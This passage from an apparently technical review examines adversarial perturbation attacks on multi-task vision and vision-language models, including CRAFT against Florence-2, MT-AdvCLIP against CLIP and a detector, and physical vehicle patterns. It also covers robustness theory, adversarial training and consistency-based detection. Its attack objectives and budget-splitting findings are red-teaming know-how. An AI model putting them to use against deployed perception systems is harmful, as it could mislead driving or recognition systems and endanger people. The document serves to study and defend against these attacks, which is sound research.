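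This suits an attacker who can send a different image to each model. In the test on the Office-31 dataset, three separately trained classifiers each handled pictures from a different source. In the NYUv2 test, a single network made all three predictions from one photograph, so an attacker who submits one photograph can use only one of the three perturbations. The paper doesn't report what the depth perturbation does to segmentation, so its NYUv2 scores can't be compared with those of a joint attack.

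Sharing the encoder made little difference to the damage on NYUv2. The table gives results at a budget of 5:

| Perturbations | Segmentation, mIoU | Depth, absolute error | Normals, mean angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.63 | 0.630 | 33.01° |
| From three separate generators | 1.34 | 1.851 | 69.23° |
| From the shared encoder | 1.29 | 1.796 | 69.71° |

The shared design helped mainly by being smaller and faster, with 1.33 million parameters instead of 3.77 million. It made all three perturbations in 126 milliseconds instead of 342.

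On Office-31, universal perturbations made with a shared encoder changed 88.8% of predictions on average at a budget of 5, compared with 80.7% for separate generators. At a budget of 10, the rates did not differ. With perturbations made for each image at a budget of 5, sharing raised the rate by 15 points on one classifier and lowered it by 9 on another. Sharing an encoder can therefore still help some tasks at the expense of others, even when a single image doesn't have to serve them all.

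The perturbations also worked on a second multi-task network, trained on NYUv2, that the generator had not seen. The network's mIoU fell from 21.00 to 8.84 and its depth error rose from 0.637 to 1.414. Relative to clean scores, the damage was 47% to 66% of the damage to the original network, depending on the task.

### Splitting the budget between two models

Liu, Liang and colleagues wanted one perturbation for both CLIP and the detector. Their method, MT-AdvCLIP, attacks them one after the other:

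- It raises the detector's own loss with a perturbation of at most 6/255.
- It then adds a perturbation of at most 2/255 that pushes CLIP's output away from its clean output. The objective is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, here CLIP's probabilities over the candidate texts.

The abstract describes a "task-aware feature aggregation loss", but both objectives in the method use the models' outputs. There are no task weights, because the attacker never adds the losses. The split of the budget does the same job:

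| Budget for the detector | Budget for CLIP | Detection lost | Retrieval lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 6/255 | 40.0% | 99.4% |
| 4/255 | 4/255 | 45.8% | 99.1% |
| 6/255 | 2/255 | 78.8% | 99.5% |

A perturbation of 2/255 is enough to disrupt CLIP here, which leaves the rest of the budget for the detector. The order of the attacks also matters. Attacking CLIP first with 2/255 and the detector second with 6/255 reduced detection performance by 98.0% but retrieval performance by only 14.5%.

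The sizes of the two shares probably explain this. If the detector's stage moves a pixel by 6 levels, CLIP's later change of at most 2 can weaken that move but not reverse it. If CLIP's stage comes first, the detector's stage can reverse its change at any pixel. The model with the smaller share therefore has to go last.

Liu, Liang and colleagues attribute the failure of the plain sum to both gradient conflict and dominance, but they don't report the angles between the gradients or the gradients' lengths. They also didn't try dividing each gradient by its length before adding, which would have been the simplest test of dominance. MT-AdvCLIP takes ten steps for each stage, apparently twice as many as the attacks it is compared with.

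Its exact scores are doubtful as well. The 6/255 and 2/255 split has a detection loss of 78.8% in one table and 89.8% in another, and the summed-loss attack's effect on retrieval is 15.7% in one place and 0.0% in another. The claimed average improvement of "over 39%" matches the gap to the summed-loss attack only if the 0.0% is right. With 15.7%, the gap is about 31 points. The gain on retrieval is large with either figure.

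With ZegCLIP, a segmentation model built on a different CLIP backbone, the same split cost segmentation 74.9% of its score and retrieval 91.7%.

### Attacking the features instead of the outputs

An attacker can also ignore the tasks' losses and aim at the features inside a network. *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019) takes a feature map, the grid of numbers that a network's layer computes from an image, and solves

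minimise  standard deviation of Fₖ(x + δ)

where Fₖ is the feature map at layer k. The best possible result is a map in which every value is the same, so that later layers can't tell one part of the picture from another. The argument for reaching many tasks is that any later activation that is large on natural images, because it has detected something useful, gets smaller as the map flattens. That activation could serve a classifier or a detector.

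The attacker needs no labels, task losses or task weights. An earlier version of the paper argues that the usual attacks transfer poorly between tasks because their gradients depend on one task's loss and its correct labels. It found that perturbations made using a classifier's middle layers transferred better. The conference version covers classification, object detection, segmentation, text detection and the detection of explicit content.

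An objective without task weights can still damage tasks unevenly. Liu, Liang and colleagues included a variant called dispersion amplification, which increases the spread of the features instead of reducing it. Detection performance fell 99.9% and retrieval performance 8.5%, slightly less than when they ran PGD on the detector's loss. An attacker who relies on a single feature map has no task weight to adjust to correct this imbalance.

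**A shared target for different models.** The feature-synergy method of Zhang, Gao and colleagues, which protects face photographs from editing by generative models, gives every model a target to imitate. The defender picks an unrelated picture, such as one of high-contrast stripes, and solves

minimise  Σₖ wₖ ‖ Φₖ(x + δ) − Φₖ(x_target) ‖₂²

where Φₖ is the part of model k that encodes images. If this succeeds, every model reads the face as if it were the striped picture. The objective still contains one term and one weight per model, and the weights are usually equal. Since the method also rescales the gradients to equal length, it balances the models in much the same way as an attack on task losses could.

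The scores again measure the similarity between edits made with and without protection, so the defender wants them low. Mist and Anti-Forgery are existing methods that each target one kind of model.

| Protection | Diffusion model | GAN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.852 | 0.999 |
| Mist, designed for diffusion models | 0.639 | 0.801 |
| Anti-Forgery, designed for GANs | 0.753 | 0.546 |
| Sum of both models' losses | 0.681 | 0.650 |
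| Feature synergy, 6/255 | 0.512 | 0.523 |
| Feature synergy, 2/255 | 0.646 | 0.592 |

The plain sum achieves about 80% of Mist's effect on the diffusion model and 77% of Anti-Forgery's effect on the GAN. Both figures are above the 71% that equal-length gradients at right angles would give, so they don't suggest severe conflict. But the comparison is rough because Mist and Anti-Forgery have their own objectives.

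Feature synergy also beats each specialised method on the kind of model that method targets. Some of this gain must come from a stronger objective, not from a better way of attacking the models together, because each specialised method attacks only one model. Running feature synergy on one model at a time would show how much of the gain comes from the objective.

The method is "architecture-agnostic" only in the sense that the same procedure works for several architectures. There is little evidence that one finished perturbation works on an architecture it wasn't made for. To cover a VQ-VAE, the defender has to add that model's encoder and compute a new perturbation. This lowered the similarity of the VQ-VAE's output to 0.744, compared with 0.796 for the plain sum. For DreamBooth, a diffusion-based system that the optimisation didn't include, the only evidence is example images.

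### One image under four instructions

A unified vision-language model does many tasks with one network, and a text instruction tells it which one to do. An attacker who alters an image usually can't know which instruction a user will give later. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *One Object, Multiple Lies*, built a benchmark for this problem called CrossVLAD, with 3,000 photographs, and presented it at the ICCV conference. The attacker's goal is to make the model mistake one object for another, such as a cat for a dog, under four instructions. Each has its own test of success:

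- Captioning: the caption names the new object and leaves out the real one.
- Detection: the model draws a box around the real object and gives it the new label.
- Region categorisation: the model gives the new label when asked what is in that region.
- Localisation: the model points to the real object when asked to find the new one.

For detection and localisation, the overlap between the boxes, measured by IoU, must exceed 0.6. If Sᵢⱼ is 1 when task i fails in the intended way on image j and 0 otherwise, the main score is

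CTSR-4 = average over images of ( S₁ⱼ · S₂ⱼ · S₃ⱼ · S₄ⱼ )

If the attack fails on any task, the product is zero, so an image counts only if the attack succeeds on all four. A second score, CTSR-3, counts images on which it succeeds on at least three. Targeting a specific wrong answer provides a clear criterion for success, which untargeted attacks on depth or surface normals lack.

The product changes in jumps, so PGD can't climb it. Zhao and colleagues' attack, CRAFT, works on the image encoder's features instead, and only on those that cover the object. It minimises

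max( 0, sim(F, other labels) − sim(F, new label) + 0.9 )

where F stands for the object's features and sim is the cosine similarity between F and the model's embedding of a label. This pulls the object towards the new label and away from the others. (The printed update moves up this loss instead of down, presumably a sign error.) CRAFT uses no task's loss and so has no task weights.

They compared it with attacks on each task's own loss. These are the success rates on Florence-2, one of three models they tested, at a budget of 16/255:

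| Attack on | Captioning | Detection | Region | Localisation | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning loss | 93.5% | 24.1% | 34.6% | 29.6% | 21.3% |
| Detection loss | 45.1% | 82.7% | 68.3% | 51.8% | 31.6% |
| Region loss | 52.3% | 54.8% | 70.3% | 72.4% | 42.0% |
| Localisation loss | 24.4% | 25.7% | 27.7% | 73.6% | 15.3% |
| Object features (CRAFT) | 76.5% | 56.5% | 84.9% | 64.9% | 47.1% |

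The attack on captioning shows why the joint score matters. It succeeds on its own task more often than any other attack in the table, but it succeeds on all four tasks at once for only about a fifth of the images.

CRAFT's successes on the four tasks tend to occur on the same images. If the tasks failed independently at CRAFT's rates, all four would fail on about 24% of images. They actually all fail on 47.1%, and the maximum possible is 56.5%, CRAFT's success rate on detection. This is consistent with the tasks depending on one internal representation of the object, although some images may also be easier to attack.

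CRAFT's lead over the region attack is only about five points. Zhao and colleagues didn't test a sum of the four losses, balanced or not, so their results don't show that a feature objective beats a well-weighted joint attack. Most of CRAFT's success comes from concentrating on the object. When it used features from the whole image, the joint success rate fell to 15.0%. CRAFT reached 46.0% without pushing the object away from the other labels, and adding that step raised the rate by only about one point.

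The Florence-2 figures are the safest to use. For another model, UnifiedIO-2, the reported joint scores imply an average of at least 2.44 successful tasks per image, but the success rates for the four separate tasks add up to an average of only 2.40.

A follow-up has made the ranking of methods less clear. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) keep nine candidate perturbations and repeatedly combine and alter the best ones. At 32/255 on Florence-2, they fooled all four tasks on 44.3% of images, compared with 35.5% for CRAFT and 24.6% for plain PGD. But Zhao and colleagues had reported 47.1% for CRAFT at only 16/255. The scores for the other four competing attacks are identical to those Zhao and colleagues published at 16/255, so those attacks probably had half the new method's budget.

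### One physical pattern, two tasks at a time

A pattern on a real object has to work on whichever models process images of it. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for a single vehicle surface pattern that misleads several models. Its framework, JMOF, attacks detection together with either segmentation or depth, but never all three at once.

Each task has its own objective. For detection, the attack lowers the model's confidence in any box that overlaps the vehicle and makes the features over the vehicle more uniform, much as dispersion reduction does. For segmentation, it lowers the average probability of the vehicle class over the vehicle's pixels. For depth, it lowers the average inverse depth, which makes the vehicle seem farther away.

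In a test on detection alone, the attack succeeded 82.1% of the time on convolutional detectors with both the output and feature terms, 68.8% without the feature term, and 41.7% without the output term. The feature term helped the attack transfer between models, but was a poor substitute for the task's own loss. Liu, Wang and colleagues leave the feature term out for depth estimation, arguing that depth networks rely more on the overall layout of a scene than on local detail. If they are right, one feature objective won't suit every task.

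To combine the models, Orthogonal Gradient Alignment (OGA) converts their gradients into a set of equal length at right angles to each other, and gives more weight to models that the attack has not yet fooled. The table compares OGA with a plain sum. If the attack works, detection and segmentation scores should fall and depth error should rise.

| Models attacked | Rule | Detection, average precision | Segmentation, IoU | Depth error |
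|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.78 | 83.80 | – |
| Two detectors | OGA | 41.49 | 71.39 | 7.92 |
| Detector and segmentation model | Plain sum | 57.12 | 59.35 | – |
| Detector and segmentation model | OGA | 46.59 | 37.91 | – |
| Detector and depth model | Plain sum | 64.54 | – | 20.42 |
| Detector and depth model | OGA | 46.13 | – | 56.68 |

With OGA, adding a second task weakened the attack on the detector by only about five points, and the attack damaged the second task far more than the plain sum did. Liu, Wang and colleagues credit this to resolving gradient conflict, but the improvement may come largely from correcting gradient dominance. If two gradients have the same length or are at right angles, OGA with equal weights gives the same direction as dividing each gradient by its length and adding the results. Comparing OGA with a sum of gradients scaled to equal length would have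 tested this explanation, but the cross-task comparison doesn't include such a sum.

The pattern made with OGA had uneven effects on other segmentation models, lowering one unseen model's IoU from 85.14 to 27.05 and another's only from 84.41 to 63.20. The depth results cover only the model used to build the attack, not other depth models. In the tests with a physical scale model of a vehicle, success is reported only for detectors.

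### Control over tasks, or reach beyond them

An attacker who uses task losses can see which task is holding up and give it more weight, but needs access to every model involved. A feature objective requires less access and gives up some of that control. The methods differ in how far they go in either direction:

| Method | What the attacker can adjust | Results beyond the models or losses it used |
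|---|---|---|
| Multi-Task Attack generator | Each task's own perturbation | Roughly half to two thirds of the damage on a second network |
| Dispersion reduction | Which layer to flatten | Designed to need no task's loss; tested on five kinds of vision task |
| MT-AdvCLIP | The split and order of the budget | None; it attacks both models directly |
| Feature synergy | One weight per model | Example images from one related diffusion system |
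| CRAFT | Which object and which labels | Four instructions in the same model, without using their losses |
| JMOF | Which models to include and their weights | Large drop on one unseen segmentation model, smaller on another |

The evidence that one attack can reach several tasks is strongest where the tasks share a representation. CRAFT works across instructions because they all use the encoder it attacks. Similarly, Zhe and colleagues could harm a hidden task because they knew the backbone its head relied on. Disturbing features did not achieve the same reach across CLIP and its detector, which had separate weights even though one was derived from the other.

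An attacker could combine the two approaches by keeping a separate feature objective for each model and shifting weight towards the model whose features have changed least. Pixel-space gradient projection, which Zhang, Gao and colleagues tested only on task losses, could also work on feature gradients. Either method would restore some control without task labels. However, a large change in features doesn't guarantee a large output error, so the attacker would still have to check each task's predictions.

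## What joint attacks show about the robustness of multi-task models

One perturbation has to work against every task, so a model with more tasks might be harder to attack. Mao and colleagues made this claim in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* and suggested that deep networks are vulnerable partly because people train them on too few tasks. Ghamizi and colleagues repeated the study a year later with 935 models and found that extra tasks often don't improve robustness. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the studies measure robustness and how strong their attacks are.

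### Why averaging gradients shortens them

The argument starts from a result by Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. To first order, the strongest perturbation of size ε in the Lₚ norm raises a loss L by

ε · ‖∇ₓL‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1

For an L2 budget, q is 2, so the rise depends on the gradient's ordinary length. For an L∞ budget, q is 1, so it depends on the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, as in the four-pixel example.

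Mao and colleagues apply this to the average of M task losses. If rᵢ is the gradient of task i, the joint gradient is R = (r₁ + … + r_M)/M, and its expected squared length is

E‖R‖² = (1/M²) · [ Σᵢ E‖rᵢ‖² + 2 Σⱼ﹤ᵢ E(rᵢ · rⱼ) ]

They assume that every task's gradient has the same distribution, with a mean of zero, so each squared length has the same expected value, σ². If the gradients are also uncorrelated, the dot products between them average to zero, and the expected squared length of their sum is Mσ². Dividing the sum by M gives E‖R‖² = σ²/M, or a length of about σ/√M, which is why the paper claims that vulnerability falls as 1/√M.

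For related tasks, the theorem keeps the dot products. If every pair of gradients has the same correlation ρ, its formula simplifies to

vulnerability ∝ √( ρ + (1 − ρ)/M )

With ρ = 0, the vulnerability falls to 58% of its single-task value with three tasks and to 32% with ten. With ρ = 0.4, close to the cosines that Bui and colleagues measured between classifiers, it falls only to 77% and 68%, and adding more tasks never brings it below 63%. The paper's remark that nobody could fool infinitely many tasks at once therefore applies only to uncorrelated tasks.

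Assuming that the tasks' gradients are identically distributed rules out gradient dominance, because it gives them all the same average length. The paper justifies its zero-mean assumption on the grounds that the model has converged, but convergence concerns the joint loss and the model's parameters. It doesn't by itself make each task's pixel gradient average to zero.

The proof uses the L2 norm, but the reasoning isn't specific to it. If the gradient entries are unrelated across tasks, averaging over M tasks shrinks each entry by a factor of √M, so the sum of their absolute values shrinks by the same factor.

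### A lower average can leave every task exposed

Suppose M tasks have unrelated gradients of equal length σ. Under an L2 budget of ε, a step along their sum raises each loss by εσ/√M. With four tasks, each loss rises half as much as it would under an attack on that task alone. This makes it harder for an attacker to make all four tasks fail, although the total increase in loss is twice what a single-task attack achieves. An attacker who targets only one task can still raise its loss by the full εσ, however many other tasks the model has, so the theorem offers no protection against that attack.

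When the gradients differ in length, the average increase in loss can fall even when a joint attack is no less harmful. In the four-pixel example, the best step against task 1 raises its loss by 18α. After task 2 is added, the best step against the average of the two losses is the same step, and it still raises task 1's loss by 18α. It raises the average by only 9.1α, so vulnerability measured by the average falls by about half.

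### What Mao and colleagues measured

Mao and colleagues first treated each pixel of a segmentation map as a separate task. They took a trained Cityscapes model, selected random subsets of its output pixels, and averaged the results over 20 samples. As the subsets grew, the joint gradient got shorter and accuracy under attack improved, though the improvement slowed. This slowing fits the theorem, since larger subsets contain more neighbouring pixels with correlated gradients.

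They then attacked all of a model's tasks together. On Cityscapes, a model trained only on segmentation had an mIoU of 15.75 under attack. Adding depth raised this to 16.01, and adding image reconstruction too raised it to 16.36. The depth error under attack fell from 6.81 for a model trained only on depth to 6.08 and 5.81 for the same two multi-task models. These comparisons are biased towards the multi-task models, because the attack on a single-task model could use its entire budget on one task. Some improvement would be likely even if the multi-task models were no more robust, so gains of 0.26 and 0.61 points in mIoU are weak evidence of robustness.

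Attacking only the main task avoids this problem, because the attacker uses the whole budget on the same task in both models. Mao and colleagues did this for 110 pairs of main and auxiliary tasks on Taskonomy, with 50 PGD steps and an L∞ budget of 4. They reported that the auxiliary task made the main task more robust in 90 pairs, and that the average improvement was 10.23%.

However, they trained each pair with auxiliary weights of 0.1 and 0.01 and kept the more robust model, without making a similar selection for the single-task baseline. If the extra task had no effect and the models differed only by chance, the better of the two would still beat the baseline in two thirds of the pairs, or about 73. The 90 successes exceed that number, but the selection makes the advantage look larger than it is.

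The results also varied widely by task. Training with depth raised segmentation's mIoU under attack from 13.36 to 19.32, and training with segmentation cut the error of one depth task by 59%. But training with reshading made the other depth task 17% worse, and image reconstruction got slightly worse on average when paired with other tasks.

### The replication with 935 models

Ghamizi and colleagues trained models on combinations of the same 11 Taskonomy tasks. They confirmed that extra tasks made models more robust to L2 attacks. Extra tasks didn't reliably help against L∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255, whether the attacker targeted one task or all of them, or at any other budget above 4/255. Larger networks did worse, with 80% of the multi-task models built on ResNet50 and ResNet152 more vulnerable to single-task attacks than their single-task counterparts.

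The contrast between L2 and L∞ may have more to do with the size of the attack than with the norm. The paper gives the same budget, 8/255, for both. On a 256 × 256 colour image, a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has an L2 length about 443 times that budget. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues recommend increasing an L2 budget by the square root of the number of pixel values for this reason. Without this adjustment, the L2 attack was tiny, and a first-order theorem is most accurate for tiny perturbations.

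The published L∞ results are also more mixed than the paper's conclusion suggests. Five tasks were trained in pairs with equal weights, and in 11 of 20 cases the main task was less vulnerable to PGD than in a single-task model. Every partner task made surface normals and edges less vulnerable and segmentation more vulnerable.

Two differences in method could partly explain why the results of Ghamizi and colleagues conflict with those of Mao and colleagues. Ghamizi and colleagues weighted the tasks equally in training, whereas Mao and colleagues gave the auxiliary task a tenth or a hundredth of the main task's weight in these pairs. Mao and colleagues also compared errors under attack, while Ghamizi and colleagues compared how much the error grew relative to its clean value. Suppose an extra task lowers the clean error from 2 to 1 and the error under attack stays at 10. The first score doesn't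 change, but the second rises from 4 to 9 because the error grows from a lower starting point.

### Which task the model gains

Ghamizi and colleagues argue that the vulnerability of the added task matters more than the number of tasks. They define marginal vulnerability as the change in the joint loss's vulnerability when the attacker targets one more task. With equal weights, they prove that adding task N + 1 to N others raises it by at most

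ε · ( E‖r_{N+1}‖ + maxᵢ E‖rᵢ‖ )

The first term is the average gradient length of the new task, and the second is the longest among the existing tasks. This upper limit is always positive, so it can't show whether adding a particular task helps or hurts.

For an average of losses, a tighter limit is available. The new joint gradient is (N · R_N + r_{N+1})/(N + 1), where R_N is the old one. The length of a sum is never more than the sum of the lengths, so the increase is at most

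ε · ( E‖r_{N+1}‖ − E‖R_N‖ ) / (N + 1)

Adding a task can make the average more vulnerable only if the new task's gradient is longer than the current joint gradient. This supports the emphasis on the new task, but the number of tasks still matters, because a new task has less influence on an average over more tasks.

In the four-pixel example, adding task 1 to task 2 raises the vulnerability of the averaged loss from 1.4α to 9.1α, while adding task 2 to task 1 lowers it from 18α to 9.1α. Both orders give the same model, so the labels "vulnerable" and "robust" may reflect only the lengths of the tasks' gradients, which depend on the units of their losses.

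The same difficulty affects the paper's experiment. Ghamizi and colleagues attacked a model trained on five tasks, adding the tasks to the attack one at a time. Vulnerability often increased, mostly when they added segmentation. But segmentation used a cross-entropy loss while the other tasks used L1, so some of the increase may reflect the scale of the loss. The paper also describes the joint loss as a sum. If they summed the losses in the experiment without averaging them, vulnerability would grow as √M even under Mao and colleagues' assumptions.

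### When a weak attack makes a model look robust

The task weights used in training can also make a model appear more robust than it is. Ghamizi and colleagues compared equal weights with weights that earlier Taskonomy research had tuned for clean performance. The table gives the relative vulnerability of the depth task, where 1 means the attack doubled the error.

| Attack | Model trained on depth alone | Depth and segmentation, equal weights | Depth and segmentation, tuned weights |
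|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on both tasks | – | 1.99 | 0.56 |
| PGD on depth | 5.61 | 5.74 | 1.25 |
| WGD | 13.57 | 12.86 | 12.66 |
| Auto-PGD | 23.88 | 17.17 | 18.27 |

The tuned weights seem to remove 78% of the vulnerability to PGD on depth, but against Auto-PGD, the model with tuned weights is slightly more vulnerable than the one with equal weights. Ghamizi and colleagues suspect gradient masking, in which damaging perturbations still exist but the model's gradients no longer lead the attacker to them.

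The summed-loss attack raises the tuned model's depth error by 56%, but Auto-PGD raises it by 1,827%, so testing with only the summed-loss attack would make the model look much more robust than it is. This is particularly likely to happen with a joint attack because gradient dominance can keep it from attacking depth properly.

The same pair also provides some support for multi-task training. Under Auto-PGD, both models that learned segmentation were about a quarter less vulnerable on depth than the depth-only model, a benefit that did not appear under PGD. Tuned weights reduced vulnerability to PGD in all 20 pairs, but to Auto-PGD in only 11.

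Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that developers should choose auxiliary tasks carefully instead of relying on weights. Testing every combination takes a lot of compute, so they looked for easier ways to predict vulnerability. Results from a small ResNet18 correlated at 0.94 with those from a ResNet50, and clean performance correlated at 0.98 with robustness.

These correlations may be of little help in choosing an auxiliary task. Vulnerability to PGD ranges from about 0.8 for segmentation to more than 20 for edges, so most of the variation is between main tasks. In the paper's 25 published equal-weight ResNet18 results, predicting each result from its main task's average alone gives a correlation of 0.96. A developer who has already chosen the main task would need to know how well the method ranks the possible auxiliary tasks for it.

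### Shared layers carry damage between tasks

Zhang and colleagues measured how sharing a backbone affects single-task attacks. They divided the average damage to the other tasks by the damage to the target task, both measured in ARP, so a ratio of 0 means the attack harmed only its target. The table covers six NYUv2 models under Auto-PGD.

| Backbone blocks shared | Attack on segmentation | Attack on normals | Attack on depth |
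|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| All 5 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.15 |

The trend is clearest when the attack targets segmentation. Combining these ratios with the published ARP scores shows that going from no sharing to full sharing raised the damage to the other two tasks from roughly 2% to 41%, while the damage to segmentation stayed at about 88%.

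The low ratios for depth are misleading because the attack's very large effect on depth is in the denominator. On the all-shared model, the depth attack harmed the other tasks slightly more than the segmentation attack did.

Sharing a backbone probably also weakens the protection that Mao and colleagues predict. If a perturbation that harms one task tends to harm the others, the tasks' gradients are likely to point in similar directions, so their average is shortened less. The theorem's most favourable assumption, that tasks are uncorrelated, is least plausible for models with a shared backbone, which are the models it covers.

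Zhang and colleagues conclude more broadly that sharing parameters improves accuracy but reduces robustness. The evidence for this is less consistent. On NYUv2, DGBA with Auto-PGD reached an ARP of 87.58 on independent networks and 108.57 on the all-shared model, but 122.50 on a model with almost as many parameters as the independent set, and therefore very little sharing. On Tiny-Taskonomy, ARP was higher for the independent networks (270.25) than for the all-shared model (192.85). These models also differ in clean performance, which affects ARP.

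### Training on joint attacks

Adversarial training is a more direct defence. Zhang and colleagues trained the all-shared NYUv2 model on images attacked with PGD, using one task's loss, the summed loss or DGBA. They then attacked each trained model with PGD at ε = 8. The table gives the ARP for each model, where a lower number means the model is more robust.

| Attack used in training | Tested on normals alone | Tested on depth alone | Tested with summed loss | Tested with DGBA |
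|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.36 | 105.74 | 58.79 | 88.51 |
| Segmentation alone | 6.60 | 16.70 | 19.41 | 19.92 |
| Normals alone | 10.61 | 25.52 | 25.78 | 29.26 |
| Depth alone | 8.41 | 14.12 | 18.48 | 20.31 |
| Summed loss | 6.26 | 13.16 | 16.03 | 16.62 |
| DGBA | 5.97 | 12.76 | 15.98 | 16.64 |

Every version of adversarial training helped against every attack, and DGBA's ARP fell from 88.51 to between 16.62 and 29.26. Even training on attacks against normals alone removed two thirds of DGBA's damage. Models trained on DGBA were almost exactly as robust as models trained on the summed loss, so balancing the tasks made no visible difference to the defence.

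The paper reports that DGBA was up to 18.65% more effective than other attacks on these models. That figure is the gap between DGBA's score of 29.26 and the 10.61 scored by an attack on normals alone, the weakest attack on that model. DGBA's lead over the summed-loss attack was between 0.5 and 3.5 points. One ranking changed after adversarial training, with the depth-only attack going from 17 points above DGBA on the undefended model to three to six points below it on the defended ones.

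Before any attack, the defended models' average performance was 13.75% to 16.53% below that of the undefended model. ARP leaves this loss out because it compares each model with its own clean results. If performance first drops by 15% and DGBA then reduces the remaining performance by 16.62%, the total drop from the undefended model's clean performance is about 30%. This is still far below 88.51%, but it's nearly twice the reported figure.

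Training on one-step attacks lowered clean performance less, by between 3.58% and 5.54%. The reported tests of those models also used one-step attacks, so they don't show whether the models would withstand PGD. The models trained with PGD need a stronger test too, because the main table reports their results under PGD, and the depth results of Ghamizi and colleagues show that Auto-PGD can do a lot of damage where PGD does little.

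Adding tasks can also help adversarial training protect a single main task. Mao and colleagues found that an auxiliary task improved segmentation under attack by up to 2.40 points of mIoU and reduced the depth error by 8.4%. Their multi-task models trained on two sets of attacked images per batch, one from an attack on the main task and one from an attack on all tasks, while the single-task models trained on only one set. The extra training may account for some of the gain.

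*GAT* (2023), which combines adversarial training with selected auxiliary tasks, reports a larger effect on medical images. On the CheXpert dataset, the method raised AUC under attack from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 83%. AUC measures how well a classifier separates positive from negative cases. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 56.21% accuracy under attack and outperformed eight other forms of adversarial training.

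### Checking whether the tasks agree

Having several tasks can also help a defender notice an attack. The detector in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* compares an object detector with an instance segmentation model on driving scenes. It counts a match when both models find an object in the same place and give it the same label. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of the share of each model's objects that match, which simplifies to

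C = 2 × matches / (objects found by one model + objects found by the other)

If the two models find ten and eight objects and agree on six, the score is 12/18, or 0.67. A score below a chosen threshold raises an alarm.

The table gives results for one pair of separate networks with different backbones. Average precision measures how well each model finds and labels objects, and higher is better.

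| Attack | Object detection, average precision | Instance segmentation, average precision | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On object detection | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On instance segmentation | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| On the sum of both losses | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

The detector could recognise the joint attack because adding the losses pushes both models towards mistakes, but not towards the same ones. One model may detect a nonexistent pedestrian where the other misses a car, and both errors lower the score. The joint attack was harder to detect than either single-task attack. An attacker who also tries to make the outputs agree can raise the score further, though the attack then does somewhat less damage, and the detector still distinguished most of those images from clean ones.

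Attack detection worked best when the two models had similar backbones, although attacks also transferred more easily between such models. An attack on a detector with a ResNet50 backbone reduced the average precision of a separate ResNet50 segmentation model from 19.8 to 1.5. The two models still made different errors, predicting different numbers, sizes and labels of objects. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the AUC for separating clean images from images with one model under attack was 99.9% for the best pairs. Smaller perturbations were harder to detect but also did less damage.

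Mao and colleagues argue that if an attack spoils one task's prediction, a car can still use the other's. But a consistency score alone doesn't show which prediction is reliable, and after a successful joint attack neither is usable. The car would need another sensor or a safe way to stop.
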